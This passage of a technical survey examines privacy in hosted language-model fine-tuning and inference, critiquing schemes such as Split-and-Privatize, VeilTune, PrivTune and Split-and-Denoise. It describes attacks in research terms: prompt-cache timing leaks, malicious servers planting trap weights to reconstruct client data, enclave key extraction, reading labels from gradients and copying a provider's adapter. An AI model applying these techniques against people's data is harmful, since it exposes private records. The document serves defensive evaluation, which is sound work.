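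A court can only make a provider preserve data it has. If customers had added noise to their data before sending it, the same order would have preserved only the noisy version. The zero-retention customers were also safe, but they rely on OpenAI's claim that it stores nothing, which they can't check. The news organisations have since accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and asked the court to sanction it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

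### Leaks to other customers

A provider that holds plain text can also expose it by accident. Many services store their computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. The second reply then starts sooner, so one customer can time the replies to test guesses about what another has written. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit of 17 commercial API providers in the second half of 2024, which detected this kind of storage at eight of them. Seven of the eight shared it between users.

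Even a curator that adds exactly the right noise can leak information indirectly. Zhou and colleagues cite research on steps outside training, such as removing duplicate records beforehand. Whether the curator removes one record depends on whether a similar one is present, so these steps can reveal who is in the data even when the training satisfies differential privacy.

### Aggregators that change the model

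Secure aggregation is meant to remove the need for anyone to see individual updates. In a typical design, pairs of customers agree on random numbers that cancel out. If one customer adds 831 to its value and another subtracts 831, the server can compute the sum of the two values but not either value.

The server still decides which model each customer trains, and usually which customers take part. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) showed that a dishonest server can use its control of the model to recover customers' data. Like UTR's word bag, their attack exploits neurons that respond to only one input in a batch. An ordinary model has few of these when the batch is large, so they rescaled the weights to produce many more. From batches of 100, they perfectly recovered more than half of the images in one test and more than 65% of the film reviews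 in another.

These altered weights, called trap weights, leave the model's design unchanged and are much harder to notice than earlier modifications, some of which set large blocks of weights to zero. The attack requires a server with a small sample of similar data and a model with a suitable layer. The server can limit the attack to a few customers in a few rounds, so that the shared model still trains properly.

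These tests used gradients from individual customers, which secure aggregation would have hidden. But a server can get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different customers. Boenisch and colleagues describe earlier work by Pasquini and colleagues that isolates one customer's update this way, and propose sending trap weights to that customer. MineGrad later used the same method to recover text from LoRA updates. A server that chooses the participants could also fill a round with its own accounts and subtract their updates from the total.

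These failures matter even more when customers rely on secure aggregation to reduce their noise. Each customer can add noise with standard deviation sC/√n. The sum then contains noise of sC, as much as a curator would have added, so it is just as accurate. But each upload has only 1/√n of the noise it would need on its own. In the example with s = 10, an observer who isolated one upload from a group of 100 could choose between the two most different candidates correctly 84% of the time, compared with 54% at full noise. In a group of 10,000, the observer would almost never be wrong.

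Encryption can keep the server from reading a customer's update even if the server isolates it. In *SHE-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), customers use homomorphic encryption, which lets a server do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. Encrypting a whole adapter takes a lot of computation, so customers encrypt only the columns of the matrix A that matter most to the model's output. Liu and colleagues report that this reduces the computation needed for encryption by 99.8% compared with their baseline, and that the attacks they tried recovered nothing from batches of eight or more.

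All customers in this system share one decryption key, which the server doesn't have. If any customer gave the server that key, the server could read the encrypted part of everyone's uploads. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that no customer colludes with the server. They mention giving customers separate keys as a possible extension.

### Shuffling

Shuffling is a compromise between central and local noise. Each customer adds noise to its own message and sends it to a shuffler, which removes the sender's name and passes the messages to the server in random order, so the server doesn't know who sent each one. The shuffler does know, but customers can encrypt the messages so that only the server can read them.

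Suppose 10,000 people, including Anna, answer the coin-flipping survey through a shuffler. The server receives the yeses and noes in random order, so it can learn only how many there are of each. Even if it knew the true answer of everyone except Anna, the others' coin flips would vary the number of yeses by a standard deviation of about 43, while Anna's answer changes that number by at most one. Treating the coin flips as Gaussian noise, with δ at one in a million, gives an ε of about 0.12, compared with 1.1 for Anna's answer on its own.

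Customers can use this gain to improve accuracy by adding less noise than they would need without the shuffler. But much of the protection depends on many people taking part. With only 100 people, the coin flips vary the count by about four, so much of the benefit disappears.

If the shuffler secretly tells the server who sent what, customers are still protected by their own noise, whereas a curator's customers would have no protection if it leaked their data. How much protection remains depends on the noise. If a customer chose a local ε of 8 because it expected the shuffler to provide the rest of the privacy, an attacker could distinguish between two candidates with up to 99.97% accuracy.

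Shuffling suits short, standard answers from large crowds better than adapters from a dozen companies. Removing a company's name from its adapter provides little anonymity if a classifier like Rane's can link that adapter to the company's others. To prevent this linking, the customers' noise would also have to hide the similarities among a company's adapters.

### Secure hardware

Processors with confidential computing run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Before sending any data, a customer can request an attestation from the chip, which is a statement of which software it is running, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. Customers therefore trust the manufacturer to have built a chip that keeps both the data and the key secret, even from the machine's owner.

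SecurityWeek reports that in 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker could also defeat Nvidia's protection for graphics processors by running AI software unprotected while still passing the attestation check. A customer would see a valid signature and have no reason to suspect that the provider could read everything.

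TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine. According to OffSeq's *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets from Intel and AMD*, Intel and AMD say that their chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks, and nobody is known to have used TEE.fail outside research. Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that these chips are supposed to stop attackers who have physical access.

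Schneier's objection is strong for customers of a hosted model, because the provider or its data centre has physical access to every machine. An honest-but-curious provider wouldn't tamper with its own hardware, and the chips still make it much harder for a remote intruder or an inquisitive administrator to read customers' data. They give less protection against a provider willing to cheat or an employee with physical access to the machines.

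A protected machine also doesn't protect everything that runs inside it. None of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed tested whether customers' prompts stay private from one another when such a machine shares stored prompt openings between customers.

### VeilTune and the dealer

Cryptography lets people train a model on private data without showing the data to anyone. In secure multi-party computation, two sides split every number into random shares and calculate with them. For example, 7 might become 1,000 on one side and −993 on the other. Real systems draw the shares from such a large range that neither share reveals anything by itself.

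*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a provider's LoRA adapter on a customer's labelled examples. The customer runs the early layers of the public base model on its own machine, then splits the resulting activations and the labels into shares. The provider splits its adapter in the same way. In each training step, the two sides jointly compute the prediction, the gradients and the adapter update on these shares. The only output is the finished adapter, which goes to the provider. The customer never sees the adapter, which earlier protocols allowed it to copy.

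Each side can add shares, or multiply them by the model's public weights, without contacting the other. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder and requires a dealer. Suppose the customer's secret is x = 7 and the provider's is y = 3. The dealer picks two random numbers, say a = 12 and b = 5, and gives each side a share of a, of b and of their product, 60. The two sides reveal only the differences x − a = −5 and y − b = −2. They can then calculate shares of the answer from

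xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b) = 60 − 25 − 24 + 10 = 21

The provider sees −5 but cannot learn anything about x from it as long as a is secret. If the dealer tells the provider that a = 12, the provider adds 12 to −5 and gets x = 7. It could do this for every secret number that enters a multiplication, including those derived from the customer's text. The messages between the two sides would be the same, so the customer could not detect this.

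Xie and colleagues assume the dealer colludes with neither side, and they used a trusted dealer in their tests. Two parties can generate these random numbers themselves with additional cryptography, but that adds overhead that VeilTune's reported figures don't include.

On four classification tasks with RoBERTa-large, a model of about 355 million parameters, VeilTune was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. Its low-compute method of rounding shares occasionally produces a wildly wrong number, so VeilTune checks the size of the gradients in secret and skips any step that looks corrupted. It skipped about 10% of steps on the shortest texts and half on the longest. Without the check, accuracy on one two-way classification task fell from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to guessing.

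The main overhead is communication. The table gives the figures for a full training run, excluding the dealer's random numbers. The fast network carried 3 gigabits per second and the slow one 200 megabits.

| Task | Average text length | Training examples | Data exchanged per side | Time on the fast network | Time on the slow network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 17 tokens | 32 | 3.9 TB | 2.5 hours | 27.7 hours |
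| AG News | 56 tokens | 64 | 10.7 TB | 6.1 hours | 68.1 hours |
| Yelp reviews | 100 tokens | 32 | 20.5 TB | 11.8 hours | 126.2 hours |

Training on 32 sentences of film reviews required exchanging nearly four terabytes, and the dealer's random numbers added about another terabyte. This is a large improvement on the previous best protocol, SecP-Tuning, which needed 14.2 terabytes and 8.8 hours for the same task. But the model is about a twentieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter models common in hosted services, and a clinic would have thousands of notes to train on.

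VeilTune also protects only the training process. The provider learns the length of each text, unless the customer pads them all to the same length, and it receives the finished adapter with no noise added. Xie and colleagues exclude attacks on the adapter from their security goal, so a provider could still run membership inference on it. Differential privacy limits what the adapter reveals, so a customer who wants to protect both the training process and the adapter would need noise as well as cryptography.

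### Protections that need the provider's consent

VeilTune works only if the provider agrees to run half of the calculation. The ten cryptographic and hardware protections in Zhou and colleagues' survey also need the provider's cooperation. Eight are protocols for running a model on data that the provider can't read, and researchers had demonstrated only two of those on models with at least 7 billion parameters. The ninth is confidential computing on graphics processors. The tenth, zkLLM, proves that the provider ran the right model, which helps a customer who fears being overcharged for a cheaper model but doesn't hide the customer's text.

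Some providers let outsiders check their systems. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, uses attestation, publishes copies of its software, and is designed to retain no data after a request. Customers of other providers can ask for similar arrangements, and a large hospital group may have enough bargaining power to get them.

Smaller customers can't rely on regulation for this. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU AI Act and NIST guidance, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model handled their request. A customer that can't get the provider's cooperation has only the survey's five schemes for altering or withholding parts of a prompt. These protect explicit details such as names better than the overall meaning of a request, and the three that use differential privacy apply their guarantee to each word separately.

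## Split-and-Privatize: fine-tuning a hosted model on noised text representations

A customer that adds noise to its own data doesn't have to trust a curator, but the provider then has to train on the noisy data. *A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from ByteDance and Nanjing University, proposed a way to do this with split fine-tuning. The design is meant to let the customer avoid sharing its text and the provider avoid sharing most of its model. A revised version, *SAP*, appeared at the AI conference IJCAI (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

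In the simplest version, the customer holds only the embedding table:

1. The provider sends the customer the embedding table and keeps all the layers after it.
2. The customer looks up the embedding of every token in its training texts and adds a random vector to each.
3. The customer replaces each noised vector with the nearest embedding in the table, so that every vector again belongs to a real token.
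4. The customer sends all the noised texts to the provider, once.
5. The provider runs a batch of them through its layers and sends back the output.
6. The customer compares the output with the correct labels, which it has kept, and returns the gradient of the error with respect to that output.
7. The provider uses the gradient to update a LoRA adapter, then goes back to step 5 with the next batch.

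Split-and-Privatize uses the metric-privacy noise that Feyisetan and colleagues designed for words, with η (eta) in place of ε, so a smaller η means more noise. After fine-tuning, the customer adds the same kind of noise to its queries.

After step 3, "Anna has type 2 diabetes." might become "Maria has type 2 asthma." The provider can read this because it knows which token each embedding belongs to. If the customer's side holds only the embedding table, sending noised representations amounts to sending the text with some words swapped.

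### How many words the noise changes

Most of the tests used RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers, called encoder blocks in the papers. The main dataset was SST, a collection of sentences and phrases from film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative. Shen and colleagues measured protection as "empirical privacy", which is one minus the success rate of an attack. The attack here looks up the nearest token to each vector that the provider receives, and it recovers 100% of the tokens when there is no noise. Noise changes some tokens before they reach the provider, and the attack recovers only the changed versions, so empirical privacy is the share of tokens that the noise changed.

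The table gives Shen and colleagues' results on SST. An epoch is one pass over the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning, with no split and no noise, reached 95.9% accuracy.

| η | Empirical privacy, one noised copy | Accuracy, one noised copy | Empirical privacy, fresh copy each epoch | Accuracy, fresh copy each epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50.8% | 80.8% | 18.5% | 81.1% |
| 50 | 35.5% | 88.2% | 7.5% | 88.2% |
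| 60 | 13.3% | 94.0% | 0.9% | 94.1% |
| 70 | 3.6% | 95.3% | 0% | 95.5% |

At η = 50 with a single copy, the provider receives nearly two-thirds of the tokens unchanged, and the model makes almost three times as many mistakes as it would with ordinary fine-tuning. Hiding half the tokens lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. The token figures describe one simple attack. The formal guarantee at η = 50 is much weaker, since it allows the odds between two words at distance 1 to shift by a factor of e⁵⁰.

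Noise also hurts accuracy less in sentiment classification than in some other tasks. *SAP* also tests the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, with η from 500 to 800. These values aren't comparable with RoBERTa's, because the two models have different embeddings. At η = 800, accuracy on SST fell only from 95.7% to 94.0%. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, the same setting cut the score from 82.7 to 67.8, and η = 500 cut it to 10.6. The answer to a SQuAD question is often a name or date in the passage, so changing one word can make the right answer impossible to find.

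### Sending a fresh copy each epoch

The last two columns of the table come from a variant in which the customer also trains its embedding table. The embeddings then change during training, so the customer has to send its texts again in every epoch, each time with new noise. Empirical privacy at η = 50 fell from 35.5% to 7.5%, although Shen and colleagues had hoped that a changing table would make the tokens harder to identify. The table changed so little that the provider could still look up tokens in the original one, and it now had several independently noised copies of each token to work from.

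This is an example of composition in differential privacy. If each copy hides a token with probability 0.355, the chance that three independent copies all hide it is 0.355³, or about 4.5%. Shen and colleagues don't give the number of epochs, but 7.5% is roughly what three copies would produce if some tokens are easier to hide than others. The parameters add up in the formal guarantee, so three copies at η = 50 are guaranteed no more protection than one copy at η = 150.

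The 7.5% figure somewhat overstates the damage because it counts a token as recovered if any copy contains it, whereas a real attacker would have to work out which copy was right. If three copies each have 64.5% of their tokens correct and the wrong tokens are all different, an attacker who picks the most common token at each position, guessing at ties, would be right about 79% of the time. An attacker could do better by using a language model to choose the candidate that fits the sentence. With more epochs, even simple voting would recover nearly every token.

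Customers gain almost no accuracy in return for this loss. At η = 50, accuracy rose by 0.08 percentage points, which is less than one sentence in a test set of 872. A customer should therefore freeze its layers, add noise once, store the result and reuse it in every epoch. It should also reuse the stored version when fine-tuning a second model on the same records or querying the finished model about one of them.

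*SAP* leaves out the repeated-release results. It describes training in general terms as a loop in which the customer computes, noises and sends representations until the model converges. An engineer who followed this literally might send freshly noised copies of the same representations without realising that each release weakens privacy.

A scheme that needs to send new activations in every epoch has to divide one privacy budget among the epochs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide it unevenly in *An epoch-weighted privacy budget allocation framework for fine-tuning large language models*. They found that models become more sensitive to noise as training goes on, so they add less noise in the more sensitive epochs. They report better accuracy than with an even split at the same level of privacy.

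### Protection that comes from depth

According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, Split-and-Privatize improves empirical privacy by 62% on SST and lowers accuracy by 1%. The privacy improvement is 65% in the 2025 version. In both cases, the customer runs the embedding table and the first six of RoBERTa's 24 blocks. The table gives the 2025 results, with accuracy in brackets.

| Blocks on the customer's side | No noise | η = 65 | η = 50 |
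|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.7% (95.8%) | 25.8% (95.3%) | 46.0% (91.1%) |
| 4 | 37.8% (95.7%) | 45.3% (94.9%) | 68.0% (90.4%) |
| 6 | 59.2% (95.5%) | 64.8% (94.8%) | 75.2% (90.5%) |

The headline figure is the 64.8% in the bottom row. It is already 59.2% before the customer adds any noise, so the noise adds 5.6 percentage points.

The 59.2% is only the share of tokens that one attack, published in 2020, failed to recover after six blocks. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a framework for testing the privacy of split models, warns about this situation, in which a defence can look effective even though the attack already fails without it. Newer attacks can recover tokens after more than six layers, as Dong and colleagues did on Llama-3-8B. In RoBERTa, unlike Llama, each token's vector also depends on the tokens after it, so an attack can't search from left to right as SipIt does. ActInv doesn't need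 that order because it adjusts all the tokens at once, so the six blocks might protect very little against an attack of this kind.

The two versions of the paper also seem to apply the noise in different places. With six blocks and η = 45, the 2023 version reports 61.3% empirical privacy and 95.1% accuracy, while the 2025 version reports 80.5% and 86.8%. The later accuracy is close to the 87.3% that *SAP* reports for the embedding table alone at the same η, which suggests that the customer now adds the noise to the embeddings, before the blocks. If so, the blocks are post-processing, which may hinder an attacker but doesn't strengthen the formal guarantee.

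### Sparing the most useful words

Both versions try to recover some accuracy by adding less noise to the words that matter most for the task. For classification, the customer scores each token t in each class c by how much more common it is there than in the other classes:

score(t, c) = Σ ln( p(t | c) / p(t | c′) ), summed over every other class c′

If "dull" makes up 0.2% of the tokens in negative reviews and 0.02% in positive ones, its score for the negative class is ln 10, or about 2.3. In the 2023 version, the highest-scoring tokens receive no noise, up to 1% of the tokens in the training data. Exempting them from noise reduced the loss of accuracy on a set of sentences from financial news, with η = 50, from 6.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while empirical privacy fell from 38.9% to 38.3%. It didn't help much on a task where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing,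 because no single word is enough to determine the answer.

The average doesn't show which words lose their protection. Suppose a clinic trains a model to sort its notes by illness. "Diabetes" is common in one class and rare in the others, so it gets a high score, and the clinic sends it unchanged every time. The words that best separate the classes may well be the ones patients most want to hide.

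Sparing a word also violates metric privacy, which requires that any output possible for one input be possible for every other input. A noised "asthma" sometimes stays "asthma", but a spared "diabetes" never becomes "asthma", so the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite and no value of η satisfies the definition. A provider that sees "asthma" and knows which words the clinic spared can be certain that the note didn't say "diabetes" there.

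*SAP* scales the noise instead of removing it, giving each token its own η, which rises with the token's score. For text generation, where there are no classes, the score comes from how much attention the other tokens pay to it. On the financial sentences with a base η of 50, this version reached 50.0% empirical privacy for a loss of 2.7 points, better than the 2023 version on both counts. No token is fully exposed, but the usual proof of metric privacy assumes that every word gets noise from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply when noise levels differ, and *SAP* doesn't provide another proof. The customer also calculates the scores from its private texts and labels without adding noise to them, so the pattern of noise depends on private data.

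### The gradients that the customer returns

Split-and-Privatize keeps the labels on the customer's machine, but the gradient in step 6 can reveal them. For the standard classification loss, the gradient with respect to the model's class scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the model gives a review a 70% chance of being positive and 30% of being negative, and the right answer is negative, the gradient is

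(0.7, 0.3) − (0, 1) = (0.7, −0.7)

The only negative number in this gradient marks the correct class, so a provider that produced the scores and receives the gradient can read off every label, such as the illness in the clinic's case, whatever noise the customer added to the text. Shen and colleagues tested attacks on the text and on attributes such as a blogger's gender, but did not test whether the provider could recover labels this way.

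The danger is greater when the customer trains a model to write text, because the label at each position is then the next token. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common alternative in which the customer runs the last layers as well as the first and calculates the error locally. The provider no longer sees the final scores, but activations and gradients must cross the network twice, which doubles the traffic.

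Even then, gradients leak information about the text. *DualGuard* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested metric-privacy noise on three models with this layout and scored each attack from 0 to 100 by how much of the text it recovered. On GPT-2 Large and a set of maths problems, the noise cut the score of an attack on the activations from 88 to 44, but an attack on the returned gradients scored 87, up from 81 without noise. Averaged over all three models and four datasets, the best attack scored 90 without noise and 76 with it, while the noise lowered the quality of the models' output by about 18 points. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (2026) concludes that tests on activations alone can't support a claim of privacy if gradients also cross the network.

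Stronger noise on the activations doesn't solve the problem. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that a provider with a copy of the last layers can use them to predict the next token from the activations it has processed. Fine-tuning trains the model to make this same prediction, so noise that ruins it also ruins the training. Their solution, PrivPair, gives the customer two small secret networks, one to distort the activations before they leave and one to repair what comes back. DualGuard, a related approach, trains the customer's own layers away from the public versions, which lowered the best attack's average score to 17. Both depend on the provider not learning what the customer changed, and neither offers differential privacy.

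### Copying the provider's adapter

The customer can also learn secrets from the exchange. In their work on VeilTune, Xie and colleagues showed that a customer using Split-and-Privatize could copy the adapter the provider was training. They assumed that the base model is public and that the adapter, which the provider had already trained on 4,000 other examples, is a trade secret.

In each step, the customer sends a batch of texts and receives the output of the adapted layers. The customer knows what it sent, including any noise, so it can match each output to its input. Without breaking the protocol, it can then copy the adapter by adding one of the same shape to its own copy of the base model and training it until its outputs match the ones it received.

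One batch of 32 texts was enough to copy the adapter closely. On SST-2, the version of SST in a standard set of language tests, the copy gave the same answer as the provider's finished adapter on 99.2% of test sentences, compared with 90.6% for a model the customer trained alone on the same 32 examples. The gap was wider on RTE, a harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the copy matched the adapter 93.0% of the time and the customer's own model 72.4%. Watching the last 100 steps instead of one barely improved the copy, so a provider can't protect the adapter by sending fewer replies.

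The attack works this well because Xie and colleagues assume that the provider returns full activations, about a thousand numbers per token. The two papers on Split-and-Privatize say only that the provider returns the model's output. Class scores reveal less than full activations. In a different system that returns only class scores, the copy agreed with the original on 93.2% of SST-2 sentences, or 97.8% when the customer slipped 512 public sentences into its batches as extra queries.

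The requirement for a public base model matters more, because Shen and colleagues designed Split-and-Privatize for providers who keep most of their model secret, and a customer without the upper layers couldn't fit an adapter to them in this way. A provider that builds its service on an open model has only the adapter to protect, and noise added by the customer doesn't protect it.

### PrivTune

Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PrivTune*, also add metric-privacy noise to the customer's activations, but they choose the direction in which it tends to push. For each token, the customer calculates a shift that makes the vector less like those of its two nearest neighbours and more like those of tokens three steps away, meaning neighbours of neighbours of neighbours. A limit on the length of the shift preserves some of the meaning. The customer then draws random noise centred on this shift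 instead of on zero, with less noise for important tokens. (The printed formula gives important tokens more noise, which contradicts the text and is probably a mistake.)

On SST with RoBERTa-large, PrivTune cut the success rate of text reconstruction attacks to 10% while lowering accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, to 92.5%. This is a much better tradeoff between privacy and accuracy than Split-and-Privatize reports. The Llama-3 tests also have a more informative baseline, since attacks recovered 82.6% of tokens from three layers before the customer added noise. Noise at ε = 10 reduced this to 8.3% and cut accuracy from 96.3% to 89.8%.

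Most of the protection seems to come from the ordinary noise. Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on blog posts with RoBERTa:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 98.3% |
| Metric-privacy noise | 11.8% | 88.1% |
| Metric-privacy noise, less on important tokens | 12.7% | 91.5% |
| The same, centred on the calculated shift | 8.8% | 92.4% |

The shift improves both numbers, but the attackers in these tests didn't know about it. Liu and colleagues assume that the customer keeps secret how it alters the activations. An attacker who knew the method could estimate where each token's vector tends to end up and compare the received vectors with those positions instead of with the original embeddings. A differential privacy guarantee doesn't depend on keeping the method secret.

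The shift can also weaken the formal guarantee, although the paper claims it doesn't. Suppose two words have vectors at distance 1. If the shifts move each vector two units directly away from the other, the centres of their noise are 5 apart, and the bound on the odds rises from e^ε to e^(5ε). Metric privacy should protect close neighbours best, but the shift is designed to move tokens away from their neighbours.

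PrivTune might also have the repeated-release problem. Its training repeats the exchange until the model converges, and Liu and colleagues don't test what an attacker could learn by combining several noised copies of one text.

### Other ways to divide the work

In *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) argue that customers and providers should compare designs on four measures at once: accuracy, how much text leaks during training and later use, how much of the model the provider gives away, and network traffic. They built three designs, called GuardedTuning, and compared them with plain split fine-tuning. In each, the customer holds the first and last few layers.

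The online design uses ordinary split training with two protections. An extra term in the training objective makes the customer's activations less correlated with the embeddings, and both sides round most of the numbers they send to eight bits. In the gradient-free design, the customer trains only the last layers, so it never sends gradients to the provider, and rounding is the only protection for the activations. In the offline design, the provider sends a cut-down copy of its middle layers, and the customer does all the training locally. The provider's full middle layers are used only when the customer runs the finished model.

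The table gives results for OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer model, on a set of general-knowledge questions. The leak scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the attacker's reconstruction matches the text.

| Design | Accuracy | Leak during training | Leak during use | Training traffic | Layers the provider gives away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split fine-tuning | 31.2% | 88.2 | 87.5 | 14.1 GB | 4 |
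| Online | 32.2% | 38.7 | 21.2 | 4.3 GB | 4 |
| Gradient-free | 26.9% | 24.0 | 21.6 | 2.6 GB | 4 |
| Offline | 27.4% | Nothing sent | 21.3 | 2.6 GB | 4, plus 8 of the 20 middle layers |

Without fine-tuning, the model answered only 4.6% of these questions correctly, so every design keeps most of the benefit of fine-tuning. The online design is the most accurate on most tests, and the gradient-free design is usually the least accurate. Shi and colleagues report a loss of less than 1.5% in almost all cases. That is about right for the online design, but the other two lose up to 4.3 percentage points compared with plain split fine-tuning.

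None of the three designs adds calibrated noise, so none has a formal guarantee, and their low leak scores may depend a lot on which attack was used. In the gradient-free design, eight-bit rounding alone cut the leak score during use from 87.5 to 21.6. But Qu and colleagues found that eight-bit rounding barely hindered their Prompt Inversion Attack on a much larger model. Shi and colleagues' attack starts with a network trained to turn activations back into text, and rounding may make that network less accurate without removing the information.

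The offline design is the only one whose protection during training doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, because the customer sends nothing while training. However, the provider has to give the customer a working imitation of its model, and Shi and colleagues leave open how much the customer could learn from it about the original.

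## Split-and-Denoise and other designs for private inference

A customer that only wants to query a finished model can repair some of the damage done by the noise it adds, because it knows exactly what that noise is. *Split-and-Denoise* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2023; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024) uses this idea in a system for customers that want a text embedding, a single vector that represents a whole text. Customers can then train their own small classifier on these vectors, for example to tell whether two questions mean the same thing.

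1. The customer looks up the embedding of each token on its own machine.
2. It adds a random vector to each one, shortens any result that is longer than the longest real embedding, and sends the results to the provider.
3. The provider runs the rest of the model on these noised vectors and returns one text embedding.
4. The customer feeds the reply into a small local model called the denoiser, together with the noised token vectors and the exact noise. The denoiser outputs a corrected text embedding.

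The customer adds the same metric-privacy noise as in Split-and-Privatize, again with η as the budget, but sends the noised vectors instead of replacing each with the nearest real token.

The provider trains the denoiser in advance on about 100,000 public texts. It computes each text's embedding with and without noise added to the text, then trains the denoiser to turn the noisy embedding into the clean one. Training took between 3 and 30 hours on one graphics card, depending on the model. The customer downloads the denoiser once, but needs a new version if the provider changes its model substantially.

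### Why the correction costs no privacy

The customer runs the denoiser on its own machine after sending the noised vectors to the provider, and nothing it does there can change what those vectors reveal. The denoiser itself contains no private information, since the provider trained it on public text.

The post-processing rule doesn't apply to denoising, because the denoiser uses the original text again. The correction causes no further privacy loss because its result stays with the customer. If the customer later sent the corrected embedding to the provider, or published a classifier trained on such embeddings, they would release private information that the original noise doesn't protect.

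A provider can't make the same correction, because it knows neither the text nor the noise. When Mai and colleagues trained a denoiser for the provider's side, it did over 10% worse in almost all cases. They also prove a lower bound on the error of certain provider-side corrections, but the bound is inversely proportional to e^(ηB), where B is the largest distance between two token embeddings. At η = 100 and B = 1, e^(ηB) is about 10⁴³, so the bound is practically zero at the budgets they mostly used.

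### How much the provider contributes

The 2024 tests used versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 with 60 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On BERT, looking up the token nearest to each noised vector recovered fewer than 1% of tokens at any η up to 500. T5 needed much smaller values of η for similar protection, because its embeddings are further apart.

Accuracy on four classification tasks fell by an average of 4% to 5%, but on some of these tasks, accuracy without noise was only slightly better than always guessing the most common label. Roughly 70% of the sentences in CoLA are grammatically acceptable, so a classifier that always answers "acceptable" would score about 70%. BERT-base scored 75.1% on CoLA without noise and 69.4% at η = 500.

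AUC is more informative because random guessing always gives 0.5. The table shows AUC for BERT-base on QQP, a dataset of question pairs from Quora.

| η | Noise without correction | Word replacement | Split-and-Denoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | | 0.516 | 0.650 |
| 50 | 0.511 | 0.512 | 0.674 |
| 100 | 0.535 | 0.513 | 0.675 |
| 500 | 0.557 | 0.513 | 0.691 |

Split-and-Denoise is clearly the best of the three, but the top row, where η = 0.01, is strange. The formal guarantee there is strong. If two texts differ in 30 tokens, each at distance 1, the total budget for telling them apart is 0.3, and an observer could be at most 57% sure which one the customer sent. Mai and colleagues measured a correlation below 0.005 between the true and noised vectors. The provider's reply can therefore contain almost nothing about the text, yet the AUC is only 0.025 lower than with a budget 10,000 times as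 large.

The denoiser is the likely explanation. It receives both the noised vectors and the noise, so it has the true text. For BERT-base, it is a transformer with six layers, half as many as the model itself, and it may be computing most of the embedding alone. Running it without the provider's reply would test this, but the published ablation tests don't include that.

If most of the useful output comes from the denoiser, the customer is paying for a service that contributes little. Split-and-Denoise still saves the customer computation on larger models, with the largest GPT-2 requiring about 95% less than running the whole model locally. It takes 0.03 seconds per text on BERT-base, compared with 420 seconds for an encrypted system called PCFT. The paper's figure for network traffic, 0.00014 megabytes for 128 tokens, can't be right, because 128 vectors of 768 four-byte numbers take up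 about 0.4 megabytes.

Mai and colleagues also tried models such as LLaMA and OPT-6.7B, but accuracy on the final tasks still needed improvement. They suspect that the noise becomes harder to correct after passing through more layers. The system also does not handle text generation, because the model feeds each token it generates back in as input for the next, and errors accumulate.

### Random rounding that provides the privacy

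*Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (Gu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes DEL, a system that can generate text and doesn't need a denoiser. The customer looks up the token embeddings and compresses each one to 1/32 of its length with a small encoder network. For Llama3-8B, this turns 4,096 numbers into 128. The customer then rounds each number at random and sends only the rounded values. The provider expands them to full length with a matching decoder and runs the model.

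Ordinary rounding gives no guarantee, because the same number always rounds to the same value. Random rounding can give one. Suppose every compressed number v lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and the customer sends one bit, meaning either +0.1 or −0.1. It sends +0.1 with probability

(0.1 + v) / 0.2

For v = 0.02, this probability is 60%. On average, the provider receives 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, which equals v. But any allowed value of v could have produced either bit. The most extreme values, 0.05 and −0.05, produce +0.1 with probabilities of 75% and 25%. These are the same probabilities as in the coin-flipping survey, so e^ε = 3, and rounding alone gives the customer an ε of about 1.1 for this number.

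Sending ±1 instead of ±0.1 would change the two probabilities to 52.5% and 47.5% and lower ε to 0.1, but it would make the received values about ten times noisier. The customer can also send more bits, which makes each value more precise but less private, because an n-bit value is the average of 2ⁿ − 1 of these random choices.

One token has 128 such numbers, and their privacy budgets add up. Gu and colleagues use a tighter accounting method called Gaussian differential privacy. It guarantees that telling two inputs apart is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single number came from, where the curves have standard deviation 1 and their centres are μ apart. With μ = 1, an observer choosing between two equally likely inputs is right at most 69% of the time. The one-bit example above gives μ = 13 for a whole token, which would let the observer be right almost every time.

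That is stricter than the published perplexity tests, which used μ from 20 to 60. These values describe the two most different vectors the encoder could produce. Real tokens are closer together, so similar words are harder to tell apart than μ suggests. The general guarantee is still very weak, so the case for DEL's privacy at these settings depends on how attacks perform in tests.

### The soft prompt and its results

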